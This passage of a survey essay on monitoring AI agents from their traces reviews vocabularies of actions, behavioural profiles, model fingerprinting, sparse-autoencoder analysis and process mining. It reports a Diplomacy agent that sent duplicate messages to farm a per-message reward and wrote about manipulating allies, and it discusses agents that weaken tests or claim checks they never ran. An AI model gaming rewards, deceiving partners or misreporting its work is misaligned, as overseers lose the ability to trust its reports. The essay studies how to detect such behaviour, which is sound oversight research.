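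The divergence was 0.250 between Claude 3.7 and the student model trained on its traces, 0.518 between generations of the same model family, and 0.533 between two scaffolds running the same model. Changing the scaffold may therefore matter as much as changing the model. But Claude 3.5 is the only model on Oderinwale's list with two scaffolds, and those two are about as different as scaffolds can be, since Agentless follows a fixed script and SWE-agent is an open-ended agent.

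The student model resembled its teacher, probably because it picked up some of the teacher's habits. Both ran in SWE-agent, but that alone is unlikely to explain the resemblance, because different generations of Claude also ran in it and were much less alike. This is only one teacher-student pair, though, and there is little sign that the resemblance helped, since the student shared 20.4% of its teacher's tool signatures in successful runs and 19.3% in failed ones.

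Two agents can also look alike because a task leaves them no choice. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this effect. For each task, they set aside the tools that every successful model had used and checked whether two models made the same choices about the optional ones. For example, every agent has to call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, but only some look up the reservation again to check it. Yang and colleagues compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi-K2, from another company, agreed with it on 82.6% of optional choices, slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 81.0%.

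That alone doesn't show that Kimi-K2 learned from Claude, so Yang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, training a student on a known teacher. On their full measure, which also covers habits such as checking a change after making it, the student became more similar to the teacher and less similar to an unrelated model. On ordinary similarity measures, it became more similar to both, as one would expect if it had simply become more competent. The experiment is better evidence of inherited habits than a single pair of models, but it used features that people designed, not learned ones. Divergences between learned units could benefit from the same correction, since frequent units may well be the ones a task requires.

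### Predicting the next action and the outcome

A vocabulary might also help an overseer anticipate what an agent will do. Oderinwale predicted each agent's next action and compared the result with a baseline, presumably always guessing the most common action.

| Agent | Units covering 90% of its behavior | Baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent | 42 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-4o in SWE-agent | 49 | 27% | 60% |
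| Claude 4 in SWE-agent | 35 | 51% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 in Moatless | 12 | 65% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 in Agentless | 1 | 31% | 82% |

Agentless gains the most over the baseline because its actions follow a fixed order. Claude 4 and Moatless gain little because a single action already dominates their traces. The large gains for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o in SWE-agent show that recent actions help predict the next one. Oderinwale does not compare the predictions with a simple table of which action usually follows which, so the gains are not evidence that longer units help.

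The evidence on outcomes is weaker. Oderinwale matched each of 289 traces with the most similar other trace and predicted that both would have the same outcome. Matching by structural patterns gave an F1 of 0.347, compared with 0.13 to 0.24 for random matches. Matching by written descriptions of what the agent did gave only 0.177, so the actions seem more informative than the agent's account of them.

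But random neighbors are a weak baseline. The 289 traces appear to come from Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent, which solved 23.9% of its tasks. If so, predicting success every time would give a precision of 0.239 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.386. That is higher than 0.347 and requires no information about the traces. GPT-4o also scored higher as a judge, at 0.363, but its prompt included the correct fix.

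A much simpler feature, five or more edits in a row, seems more useful here. DeepSeek-V3 in Moatless failed in 80% of runs with such a streak and 59% of runs without one. Claude 3.5 succeeded in 11% of runs with a streak and 26% of runs without one. These streaks could be a symptom of a hard task rather than a cause of failure, but they are easy to count, and a reviewer can see at once why a run was flagged.

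ProcGrep can also search for patterns, such as every run in which an agent read several files and then submitted without testing. Oderinwale scored these searches against answers produced by ProcGrep's own structural matching, so the reported F1 of 1.000 was guaranteed. Language models acting as judges scored between 0.093 and 0.278, which measures how often they agreed with ProcGrep. The difference in speed does hold up, at about a microsecond per decision for ProcGrep and roughly a second for the language models. Exact matching is also the obvious choice for questions about counts and order, provided that the alphabet has the right symbols.

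### Phases of work

*AutoSpec* is mainly a benchmark in which agents write machine-checked proofs that programs are correct, but it also fits a hidden Markov model to 114,662 of the agents' tool calls. Each call is coded as reading, writing, building, querying a server that checks the proof language, or other. The model has five hidden states, the most that gave stable results from different random starts. The eight agents share these states, but each has its own probabilities of moving between them.

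Most of the states almost always produce the same symbol. The "read" state produces a read 94.4% of the time, and the "query" state produces a query 94.7% of the time. Only one state, for drafting, thoroughly mixes symbols, with 51% writes, 22% reads and 17% builds. So the model has learned one new unit of behavior, and the other states mainly smooth over brief interruptions.

Transitions between states are more informative. After reading, Claude Opus 5.5 began drafting in 97% of cases. GLM 5.3 did so in only 43%, and usually queried the server instead before going back to reading. Both agents ran in Claude Code, so the scaffold does not explain the difference. The scaffold might explain part of the contrast between the Claude and GPT agents, because the GPT agents, which hardly ever queried the server, ran in Codex.

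If an agent stays in a state with probability a at each step, the model implies an average stay of 1/(1 − a) calls. This gives 5.4 calls for Opus 5.5's reading and over 400 for GPT-5.6 Sol's drafting. GPT-5.6 Sol could make at most 100 calls per task, so the second estimate means only that it rarely stopped drafting once it had started.

These workflows may not explain success, because the two Claude models worked in similar ways and had very different results. After a short period of writing, both nearly always queried the server and usually went back to editing afterward. Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the programs correct, while Opus 4.5 proved 3.8%. Opus 4.5 returned to its source files more often, but that could be a result of being stuck.

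The researchers used a simple ratio, rather than the Markov model, to find a problem specific enough to act on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's finished proofs cited only 10.5% of the files in a specialized verification library that the agent had opened or come across through other tool calls. The researchers therefore wrote a guide to the library and let the agent retry the 142 programs it had failed to verify. It succeeded on 34 of them, and the ratio for those cases was 43.2%. Better navigation of the library is one possible explanation, but the guide also contained ready-made lemmas and proof templates, and a second attempt may succeed by luck.

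### Eight numbers chosen by hand

Badertdinov and Golubev reduced each agent's behavior to eight numbers instead of learning units from their 143,209 traces. Four describe how much the agent explores, reads files, edits non-test files and runs tests. The other four describe the variety of its actions, how often it switches between types of action, whether it inspects its changes after the last edit, and whether it stops without a passing test after that edit. The eight numbers leave out tool names, the number of actions and whether the agent succeeded.

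They then split 413 software repositories into two halves and computed a profile on each half for 111 agent stacks (particular combinations of model, scaffold and settings). A stack's profile on one half was most similar to its own profile on the other half 85.1% of the time. A second test used 16 stacks, a related set of 12 features, and different programming languages on each side of the split.

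| Features used | 111 stacks, new repositories | 16 stacks, new languages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 90.3% |
| Only how often each action occurs | 62.6% | 87.5% |
| Only the remaining features | 56.8% | 36.3% |
| Chance | 0.9% | 6.3% |

Badertdinov and Golubev warn that the result for 111 stacks may partly reflect the tasks. Their corpus spans more than a year, and the stacks attempted different mixes of tasks. A stack given more tasks that require a lot of reading would read more in both halves, and the match would look like a habit of the stack. The language test is better protected against this problem, because its 16 stacks attempted the same tasks and the researchers subtracted each task's average. In that test, simple action frequencies accounted for nearly all of the result. The researchers therefore describe the profiles as low-level signatures of the whole stack, not as evidence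 about its reasoning.

These results aren't directly comparable with ProcGrep's. They look far better, since 111 candidates are much harder to tell apart than nine, but a profile averages hundreds of traces, which removes most of the noise, whereas ProcGrep's classifier had to recognize an agent from a single trace. Nobody has run the two methods on the same data. A very simple method can identify an agent from many runs, so success at that task doesn't show that a learned vocabulary is useful.

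The profiles also depend on the parser, and the 82.4% agreement mentioned earlier covers only the type of operation. The parser matched the consensus of at least five of the six language models 77.0% of the time on whether the target was a test file and 68.8% on whether the agent created, edited or deleted something. Badertdinov and Golubev drew the audited events from traces they had not used to write the rules, but they had no human labels, so errors the language models share would go unnoticed.

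Agents can still be identified despite such errors, and the errors may even help. If the parser always misreads one agent's unusual way of editing files, the mistake becomes part of that agent's profile and makes the agent easier to recognize. But an overseer who wants to know whether the agent changed a test would get the wrong answer.

A profile can change without any change to the model. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to extra high, its average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4, and the share of runs in which it inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. An overseer could easily mistake this for a new, more careful agent.

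### Browsing habits and interchangeable tools

Other researchers have tried to identify models rather than describe how they work. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website can identify the model controlling a visiting agent. They had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script recorded clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. They then trained a classifier on 41 hand-designed features computed from each visit. Its average F1 was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task, while random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. F1 for the most recognizable model, Seed-2.0-Lite, reached 96%.

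The classifier relied most on timing, such as how long a model pauses before acting and how much its pauses vary. Event alphabets usually leave timing out. In a smaller test with three models, features of the actions alone also distinguished the models, but less well, with an F1 of 0.70 to 0.74 compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for timing alone.

The fingerprint also depends on the scaffold, the website and the prompt. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on six models in one scaffold and tested it on the same models in another, its F1 fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about what guessing would achieve. Training on both scaffolds brought it back to at least 0.74. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon, or the reverse, also cut F1 to below 0.30. A prompt that prescribed a browsing procedure reduced it from 0.92 to 0.44, until the researchers retrained the classifier on runs with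 that prompt. Across the 14 models, recognizability had no clear relation to accuracy on the questions. The correlation was 0.14, which could easily be chance.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, avoided many of these complications by controlling the situation. They wanted to check whether a company that sells access to a model is providing that model and not a cheaper one. They gave each model 20 requests, such as scheduling a meeting, along with several tools that would do the job equally well. They repeated each request 50 times with the tools in random order and counted which tool the model picked. Their test statistic is the squared distance between two models' frequency tables. They shuffled the labels to see how large a distance chance alone would produce.

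These counts distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models, with no false alarms when Wang and colleagues compared a model with itself. When the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompt, as some providers do, the method wrongly reported a different model in 1 of 15 cases (7%), while two tests based on the models' text did so in 67% and 53%. Fifteen cases are few, but the advantage makes sense because an extra instruction can easily change a model's wording without changing which calendar tool it calls most often.

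Wang and colleagues also replaced the tool names with random strings. The counts still separated all 66 pairs of the 12 models they tried, so a preference for familiar names cannot be the whole explanation. It is not known what else drives the choices. An auditor can detect a substitution without knowing this, but needs a trusted copy of the genuine model for comparison.

### Recognizing an agent and understanding it

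A feature can identify an agent without explaining anything about it. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.6 used the shell command `sed -n` for 6.9% of its file reads, while Opus 5 used it for 57.7%. Opus 5 was also much more likely to run tests with a flag that shortens their output. These habits would help a classifier tell the two versions apart, but they wouldn't help an overseer decide whether to trust a patch. If every agent occasionally weakened a test to make it pass, that behavior would be extremely important for oversight even though it would be useless for telling the agents apart.

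Researchers who choose a dictionary's size or alphabet by how well it separates agents may end up with atoms for shell syntax and pauses. Separating agents is still a reasonable first check, because a vocabulary that cannot distinguish very different agents has probably lost too much information. But passing this check is weak evidence that the atoms are useful.

A dictionary should also have to beat simple counts. This will probably be hard, because the sparse code z is computed from x, the list of counts, and so cannot contain any information that x lacks. Given enough labeled examples, a good classifier using x should be able to predict anything that a classifier using z can. The dictionary could still be more useful when labeled examples are scarce, or because people find 200 named atoms easier to work with than 1,296 pair counts. Researchers would need to test for both advantages.

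Lugoloobi and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but without a dictionary. They trained one classifier on their 41 features alone and a neural network on those features plus the full sequence of events. The network did worse on all four tasks, with an average F1 of 60% to 73%. When they trained on one Wikipedia task and tested on another, the network did slightly better than the simpler classifier, but on Amazon it again did worse. The network may have had too little data, since there were at most 150 training runs per model on each task. Overseers will often have even fewer examples of the behavior that worries them, though, so this limit is realistic.

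A more direct test would use the same traces for a sparse dictionary, action frequencies, pair counts and a few hand-written rules, such as the one for five edits in a row, and compare how well each finds failed or dishonest runs on new tasks. If the rules do as well as the dictionary, they are the better choice, because a reviewer can check a rule without first interpreting an atom.

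## What happens when a separate model reads the traces and its features are used?

Counts of actions leave out nearly everything an agent writes, including its reasons for skipping a test. A reader model receives the trace as text, so it can use the agent's words as well as its tool calls. Researchers have tried this on agents and found behavior that nobody was looking for. However, people who tried to use the resulting descriptions often found them less useful than they sounded.

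### From text to features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues use a simple form of the method in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They have Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, read each document, and they record its activations at layer 50 for every token. An SAE that the company Goodfire had already trained on chatbot conversations turns each of these vectors into a sparse code with 65,536 possible features. The researchers then apply max-pooling, which keeps the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the document, so a document of any length becomes one list of 65,536 numbers.

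The method compares two groups of documents by counting a feature as present in a document if it activated on at least one token, then subtracting the feature's frequency in one group from its frequency in the other. If a feature for admitting uncertainty is present in 30 of 100 traces from one agent and 10 of 100 from another, the difference is 20 percentage points. A language model relabels the 200 features whose frequencies differ most and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. A language model judge then checks each hypothesis against every document, so the final percentages do not depend on the features being accurate.

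Presence becomes a poor measure when documents are long. If a feature activates by accident on one token in 10,000, it will be present in about 18% of 2,000-token documents and over 99% of 50,000-token ones. Two agents could appear to differ just because one writes more. Averaging over tokens would reduce this problem, but it would also dilute the signal from an event that happens only once.

### What the method finds in chatbot answers

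Jiang and colleagues compared three models from 2025 with nine others on 1,000 chat prompts. They also had a language model list differences between the answers and summarize them, without an SAE. The table shows the largest difference found with each approach, in percentage points above the next-highest model.

| Model | With the SAE | With a language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help (46.3) | Anticipates needs or offers to refine the answer (17.7) |
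| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in tables (38.1) | Adds summary sections (16.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with phrases like "Of course!" (50.9) | Uses extended analogies (7.6) |

The SAE found bigger differences, but not necessarily more important ones. In a comparison of two older models, the SAE picked up sarcasm and stray words like "nobody", while the language model picked up flawed reasoning and factual errors, which would probably matter more to an overseer.

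The SAE used fewer tokens than the summarizing baseline, especially with many models, because its codes can be reused. The comparisons with nine models took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and 25.3 million with the baseline. With only two groups of answers, the SAE used roughly half as many tokens as the baseline.

The SAE was also more reliable than a language model at finding correlations between features. The researchers hid ten artificial texts, including some in Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered the planted patterns, but the language model found them only when the documents were in certain orders. In the training data for the model Tulu 3, the SAE linked math prompts to answers containing "I hope it is correct". Tests confirmed that Tulu 3 had learned to add the phrase.

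The other two tasks were clustering and retrieval. Jiang and colleagues kept only features related to reasoning, which let them group math solutions by how they were argued instead of by subject. A search for a model stuck in a loop returned text that repeated itself, while a standard embedding search returned text about repetition. This could be quite useful for traces, since people want to find agents that are themselves looping.

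It is not settled whether the SAE method is better than plain prompting. When Jiang and colleagues asked for known differences between film genres, a single GPT-5 prompt scored 0.90 for similarity to the right answer and the SAE scored 0.75. On differences in tone, the two scored about the same. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reran a slightly modified version of the SAE method and found that simple LLM baselines were competitive with it at finding differences between models.

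### A dictionary fitted to the documents

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that starts from text embeddings instead. An embedding model condenses each document into one vector (here, 1,536 numbers), and the researchers train a small SAE on the vectors from their own dataset. A regression with a sparsity penalty then selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and a language model names them. The method would suit an overseer who has many traces and knows which runs failed.

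Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a poor name can cost. Let Z mean that a feature is active, Ẑ that its description applies, and Y the outcome, scaled from 0 to 1. The separation S(Z) is the difference in average Y between documents with and without the feature. Then

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ,

where δ is 1 minus the lower of the description's precision and recall, divided by the lower of the shares of documents without Z and without Ẑ. Suppose runs with a feature fail 40 percentage points more often than other runs, and both the feature and its description apply to 10% of runs. If precision and recall are 0.9, δ is 0.11, so runs that fit the description must fail at least 29 points more often. If they are 0.6, δ is 0.44 and the bound guarantees nothing.

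In tests on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses significantly predicted the outcome on new data, compared with 24 for the best of three alternatives. Processing the speeches cost $1.29, while the two alternatives that relied most on language models cost $11 and $70. But a long trace is much harder to handle than a headline, because one embedding has to represent the whole run and may well fail to capture a single suspicious edit among hundreds of events.

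Testing on new data becomes more important as the dictionary grows. With 262,000 features and a 1% significance threshold, about 2,600 would pass by chance even if none were related to the outcome. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) generates many hypotheses and tests them with formal methods designed for large numbers of comparisons. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step of HypotheSAEs to account for other variables. For agents, those variables should include the task and the scaffold. Otherwise, a feature may predict failure only because it is common on hard tasks.

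### 6,400 traces of Diplomacy

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Yan, Yu and colleagues, reports the fullest test on agents. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, to train Qwen3-235B-A22B to play Diplomacy. In this game, seven powers negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. The agent had ten tools, for tasks such as sending messages, submitting orders and writing a diary. It earned 1 point for each supply center it gained and 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases.

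Two training runs produced 6,400 traces in total. Only one run improved the agent, and most of the analysis uses 900 traces from that run. Yan and colleagues ran the traces through Gemma 3 27B and a pretrained SAE with about 262,000 features. They counted only activations on the agent's messages and tool calls, not on tool results or game updates. They then correlated each feature's activity with the training step to see which behaviors increased or decreased.

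Single features were often too narrow to be interesting, so the researchers developed a method called Meta-Autointerp. A language model describes each candidate feature and rates from 1 to 5 how much it reveals about the agent. Features rated below 3 are dropped. Using another prompt, a language model then groups features that appear in similar contexts and change in the same direction, and turns each group into one hypothesis. For example, four features, including ones for empire and royal titles, became a "Napoleon" group, whose activity rose during training. Grouping seems to matter more than the rating, since removing the rating filter barely changed how many groups passed a later test.

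For comparison, language models summarized each trace, then each batch of traces, and proposed 14 hypotheses from the summaries. These mostly concerned strategy over a whole game, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany. The SAE found more local habits, including ultimatums, switches into foreign languages and mid-thought corrections.

The most interesting behavior the researchers found using the SAE was that the agent had learned to send duplicate messages. Each message earned a small reward, which explains the habit. While investigating, the researchers noticed that the agent had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. They confirmed both habits with a text search. The agent may have generalized from messages to diary entries, but one training run isn't enough to establish that.

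Yan and colleagues also used 20 features to tell traces of the successful run from traces of the failed one. The classifier worked well from batch 6, while the rewards did not diverge until batch 9. Any two training runs may drift apart in ways unrelated to success, so more runs would be needed to tell whether this was an early warning. The signal came almost entirely from one feature, for correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. Counting successful calls to that tool would probably have given the same warning. The SAE helped identify this signal among 262,000 candidates, but there were only ten tools, so an overseer could have plotted the counts for all of them.

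This fits the argument in *Position*, by Movva, Peng and others, that SAEs may be worse than other methods at acting on concepts people already know. Once a feature has revealed duplicate messages, a text search is a better way to monitor for them than the feature.

### Do the hypotheses help anyone?

Yan and colleagues evaluated the hypotheses in three ways. First, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 of them for helpfulness and interpretability, without knowing which method had produced each. Second, three language models received pairs of short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and predicted which came later. A hypothesis passed if including it significantly improved the models' accuracy. Third, 32 volunteers did much the same task.

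| Source of hypotheses | Helpfulness (experts) | Interpretability (experts) | Passed with model judges | Volunteers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 21% | 32% |
| Grouped SAE features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 90% | 57% |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 45% | not tested |

The last column is a simple average over the hypotheses in each group. Without any hypothesis, the volunteers were right 48% of the time. The experts liked the summary hypotheses best, but volunteers who saw those hypotheses did worse than guessing. This is a good reason not to evaluate behavior features only by asking experts whether they seem useful.

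The 90% is weaker evidence than it looks because, for each pair, the researchers took one excerpt from text where the feature was active and drew the other at random. A judge could therefore succeed by picking the excerpt that matched the description, even if the behavior was equally common early and late in training. When the researchers drew both excerpts at random, the average gain from SAE features fell only from 8 to 7 percentage points, so this shortcut may not have mattered much overall. But both averages are far below the gains of 34 to 53 points that the paper highlights for its best groups.

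The volunteer study collected only 277 answers for 18 hypotheses, or about eight per hypothesis with the hypothesis shown and eight without. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy to 100%, and one about foreign languages lowered it to 20%, but a single answer could move either figure by more than ten points. Each published gain also equals the accuracy with that hypothesis minus 48%, within rounding. If the researchers used 48% as the baseline for every hypothesis, one tested on unusually hard pairs would look harmful even if it had no effect.

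The short excerpts particularly disadvantaged the summary hypotheses, because a few sentences can't show whether an agent is eliminated early less often than before. Some of the foreign-language pairs had a similar problem, because neither excerpt contained a foreign language. The study is therefore better evidence about spotting a behavior in an excerpt than about understanding a complete run, and an overseer could read more than an excerpt.

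### The 14.2% gain

The researchers then gave an untrained version of the agent a list of ten behaviors from their analysis. Over ten games each, its average score was 43.65 with the list and 38.20 without it, a gain of 14.2%. They report a t-statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006. But if the published spreads are standard deviations, those values require 20 games in each group. With ten, t would be about 2.06 and p about 0.054, so the gain could more easily be due to chance.

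Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear. The prompt contained three example passages for each behavior, so the agent also received 30 samples of how a trained agent plays and negotiates. Two of the ten items, on opposing Germany and taking calculated risks, closely match hypotheses from the summaries, although the researchers say the list came from SAE features. The control group received no extra advice. A prompt of the same length with randomly chosen passages from successful games might have helped just as much.

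The experiment suggests that the analysis yielded some useful advice about Diplomacy. It doesn't show that any particular feature improves play, or that the trained agent won because of these behaviors. Training could have made the agent both more skilled and more likely to issue ultimatums, without one causing the other. Researchers would have to add or remove one behavior at a time to test its effect on play.

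### The reader's concepts

The features come from the reader model, so its dictionary limits what an overseer can find. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the planted-text test with a smaller reader model and 16,000 features, they recovered none of the correlations. They think this was because the dictionary often lacked the relevant features. For instance, no feature's label mentioned Croatian.

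Some gaps may be deliberate. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in their main SAE, and suggest that Goodfire may have removed many harmful ones. Removing them is sensible for a public product but a problem for oversight, because the missing features may be the ones an overseer needs most.

A feature can also match a behavior in name only. In the retrieval tests, the best-matching feature for "brief answers" responded to instructions asking for brevity, not to brief text. The SAE did worse on this query than an embedding search, with an average precision of 0.434 against 0.657. (Features from SAEs have other known defects, including failing to activate on some clear examples of their concept.)

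A more serious problem is that features may reflect what the agent writes rather than what it does. Suppose one agent writes "I have carefully verified the fix" without running a test, while another runs the tests and writes nothing. A feature for careful checking might activate only for the first. In the Diplomacy study, a group of features captured the agent's reflections on its own manipulation. These features are valuable when an agent writes such reflections down, but they could miss an agent that deceived its allies without commenting on it. Detecting that deception would require comparing the agent's promises with the orders it later submitted.

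### Long traces and terse tool calls

The Diplomacy traces averaged about 50,000 tokens, but the reader processed them in overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens. Each window covered about 2% of a trace, so no feature could respond directly to both a promise and its betrayal if they were more than a window apart. Summing features over the whole trace does not restore the connection, because the sum does not record the order of events. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by using only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, the limit of the service they used. A longer window would help only if the reader represented the connection and its SAE had a feature for it.

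This method is largely untested on traces with many tool calls and little prose. The feature for ending a phase shows that a reader model can pick up correct tool use, but volunteers were right only 25% of the time when using a hypothesis about tool errors. Yan and colleagues also ran their SAE on summaries of the traces, with and without the original tool calls, and found little difference in how many hypotheses passed. But Diplomacy agents write letters and diaries, which give the reader model plenty of text even without the calls. A coding agent may instead produce long stretches of file paths, shell commands and error messages.

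Rewriting each event as a sentence before giving it to the reader model would make terse traces more like the SAE's training text, but the wording would need care. If the template turns every `edit` into "the agent fixed the file", features for repair will activate on every trace that contains an edit, including those where the agent broke something.

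## What does process mining add?

Process mining reconstructs how work is done from logs, such as a company's records of orders or loan applications. It adds a model of the order in which steps may occur and a way to compare a run with a procedure, both of which a dictionary lacks. The field also has four measures for judging such models, and one of them points to a gap in how researchers evaluate SAEs. Several groups have applied process mining to AI agents since 2025, so it is one of the few neighboring fields with direct evidence.

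### From a log to a process model

In process mining, an event records which activity happened, when, and in which case (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025, *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*). A case is one execution of the process, such as one customer's order. The events of a case form a trace, and all the traces form the event log. For agents, a case is usually one run, and an activity is one symbol of the event alphabet.

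Suppose the log contains two runs, again with S for searching, R for reading, T for testing, E for editing and U for submitting:

S R T E T U and R S T E T E T U.

Many methods start with the directly-follows graph. It has a node for each activity and an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever comes right after the first, labeled with how often that happens. Here the arrows from T to E and from E to T both have a count of 3. The graph thus contains the same pair counts as the x used for dictionary learning, summed over all traces. According to *An Interdisciplinary Comparison of Sequence Modeling Methods for Next-Element Prediction* (2018), this makes it closely related to a first-order Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current one. The graph therefore allows runs that neither agent produced, such as one that follows the arrows from S to T to U and never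 reads or edits a file.

The inductive miner builds a stricter model. *Unlocking Non-Block-Structured Decisions* (2025) describes it as a recursive search for cuts, which are ways to divide the activities into groups that follow a simple pattern. The basic patterns are sequence, choice, concurrency (any order) and loop. In the two runs above, S and R always come before T and E, which always come before U, so the miner cuts the activities into a sequence of three groups. It then splits each trace into these groups and repeats the search on each group's pieces. The pieces for S and R are "S R" and "R S", so they can occur in either order. The pieces for T and E are "T E T" and "T E T E T", so they form a loop in which the agent tests, and may then edit and test again. In the complete model, the agent searches and reads in either order, tests, repeats "edit, test" any number of times, and submits.

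The model was built from two traces, but it permits infinitely many. Some are reasonable, such as a run with ten rounds of editing and testing. But the loop can also have zero rounds, so an agent that runs the tests once and submits without editing anything would fit the model perfectly.

### Aligning a run with a procedure

Conformance checking compares runs with a model or rules that people have prescribed. Suppose a developer wants agents to search, read, edit, test and submit, in that order. An agent rereads the file after editing and submits without testing, which produces S R E R U. The atom for "submit after an untested edit" would miss this run.

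An alignment matches the run with the closest sequence that the procedure permits:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's run | S | R | E | R | – | U |
| Procedure | S | R | E | – | T | U |

Four steps match. The second R is an inserted step, and T is a skipped one. If each mismatch costs 1, this alignment costs 2, and no other alignment is cheaper. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, give the usual formula for turning the cost into a score called fitness:

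fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost if nothing matched).

If nothing matched, all five steps of the run would count as inserted and all five steps of the procedure as skipped, for a total of 10 deviations. The fitness is therefore 0.8.

The alignment is more useful than the score. An agent that inserted a read and skipped the search instead of the test would also get 0.8, even though submitting untested code is usually worse than skipping a search. A researcher can penalize a skipped test more heavily, but has to know beforehand that testing matters more.

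When a model permits more sequences, several alignments may tie for the fewest deviations. Under the model mined from the two runs, the trace S R T E R U has at least two such alignments. In one, the agent inserted a read and skipped the test after its edit. In the other, it inserted both the edit and the read after its only test. Both have two deviations, so the method may report either, and an overseer who sees only the second would not learn that a test is missing.

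### Four measures of a model

Fitness measures how well a model can reproduce the recorded traces, and precision measures how little other behavior it permits. One way to calculate precision is to take each event in the log, divide the number of different next steps the log contains at that point by the number the model permits, and average the results.

High fitness is easy to get. The flower model allows any activity at any time, so it fits every possible trace. For the two example runs, it allows five next steps at every point, while the log contains two at the start (S and R) and one everywhere else. The table compares the flower model with the mined model and with a model that has a separate path for each recorded trace.

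| Model | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Any activity in any order (flower model) | 1 | 0.23 |
| Mined model | 1 | 0.82 |
| One path per recorded trace | 1 | 1 |

*Precision and Fitness in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2021) reports a similar result, a fitness of 1 and a precision of 0.25, for a flower model adapted to events that involve several objects.

The model with one path per trace has the best scores in the table, but *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that such a model is just another way to represent the raw data. Process miners therefore also want simplicity (people can easily read the model) and generalization. *Generalization in Automated Process Discovery* (2022) distinguishes the recorded log from the system, which is the true behavior of the process, and argues that generalization should measure how well the model fits the system. This is harder to measure than the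 other criteria because nobody has a complete record of what the system can do. For an agent, a complete record would include what it does on tasks it has not yet seen.

Dictionaries can fail in the same ways. A dictionary with one atom per event type is like the flower model because it can rebuild any trace. One that memorizes every window is like the model with one path per trace.

SAE research has counterparts for three of the four measures. Reconstruction error corresponds to fitness. The number of active atoms corresponds roughly to simplicity, although a code with few atoms is hard to read if the atoms are obscure. Reconstruction error on new data corresponds only partly to generalization, because the new data usually come from the same source as the training data.

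Precision does not seem to have a standard counterpart in dictionary learning. The precision of a feature's description is a different measure, of how often the feature is active when its description applies. Researchers check whether a dictionary can rebuild real data, but rarely whether it could just as easily build data that never occur. The three-atom dictionary for the nine-event trace permits any combination of weights, including five untested submissions in one run, which is impossible if a run ends when the agent submits. One could estimate precision by combining atoms at random with realistic weights and counting how many combinations match a possible run. Low precision may be harmless if people use the atoms only as search terms, but it would be a serious problem if they used the dictionary to define normal behavior.

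### Small patterns in disorderly logs

The inductive miner works well when cases follow a common procedure. When they don't, almost any activity can follow any other, so the miner finds no cut in the directly-follows graph. It then falls back on the flower model, as *Striking a new balance in accuracy and simplicity* (2021) explains for a common variant.

*Mining Local Process Models* (Tax, Sidorova and colleagues, 2016) examines 49 working days of one bank employee who processed loan applications, a log of 2,763 events and 14 activities. The inductive miner returned exactly the flower model. A variant that filters out rare behavior removed one activity and still returned nearly a flower model. The employee switched between applications and did only some of the steps for each one, so probably no accurate start-to-end model existed. Coding agents may well leave similar logs, because they also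 interleave subtasks and skip steps that a task doesn't need. Filtering would be especially bad for oversight, because the rare steps may be the important ones.

Process miners often begin with event abstraction, which replaces low-level events with fewer, broader activities, much as an event alphabet does. But the bank log had only 14 activities, already a small alphabet, and was still too disorderly to model whole days. Tax and colleagues therefore looked instead for local process models, small patterns that typically contain three to five activities. Their algorithm starts with one pattern per activity, scores the patterns, keeps the good ones, extends them and repeats. To extend a pattern, it replaces one activity with a pair joined by sequence, choice, concurrency or a loop.

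On the bank log, this took 34 seconds and found that the employee selected, created and sent an offer in that order all 124 times. A longer pattern that begins with accepting the application covered 103 of these cases. The other 21 offers had no preceding acceptance in the employee's log for that day. A colleague may have accepted those applications, but an auditor would know which cases to check.

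Local process models are probably the closest thing in process mining to behavior features. They are larger than an event, smaller than a run, and cover only part of a trace. They also avoid the fixed-length gaps of convolutional atoms. The algorithm removes activities that are not in a pattern before it looks for matches, so a match can skip any number of other events. One pattern can also allow its steps to occur in more than one order. In a made-up log of sales staff, a standard sequence-mining method returned seven separate three-step patterns. A single local process model captured the main pattern, in which a call for bids is registered and then gets a business review and a legal review in either order.

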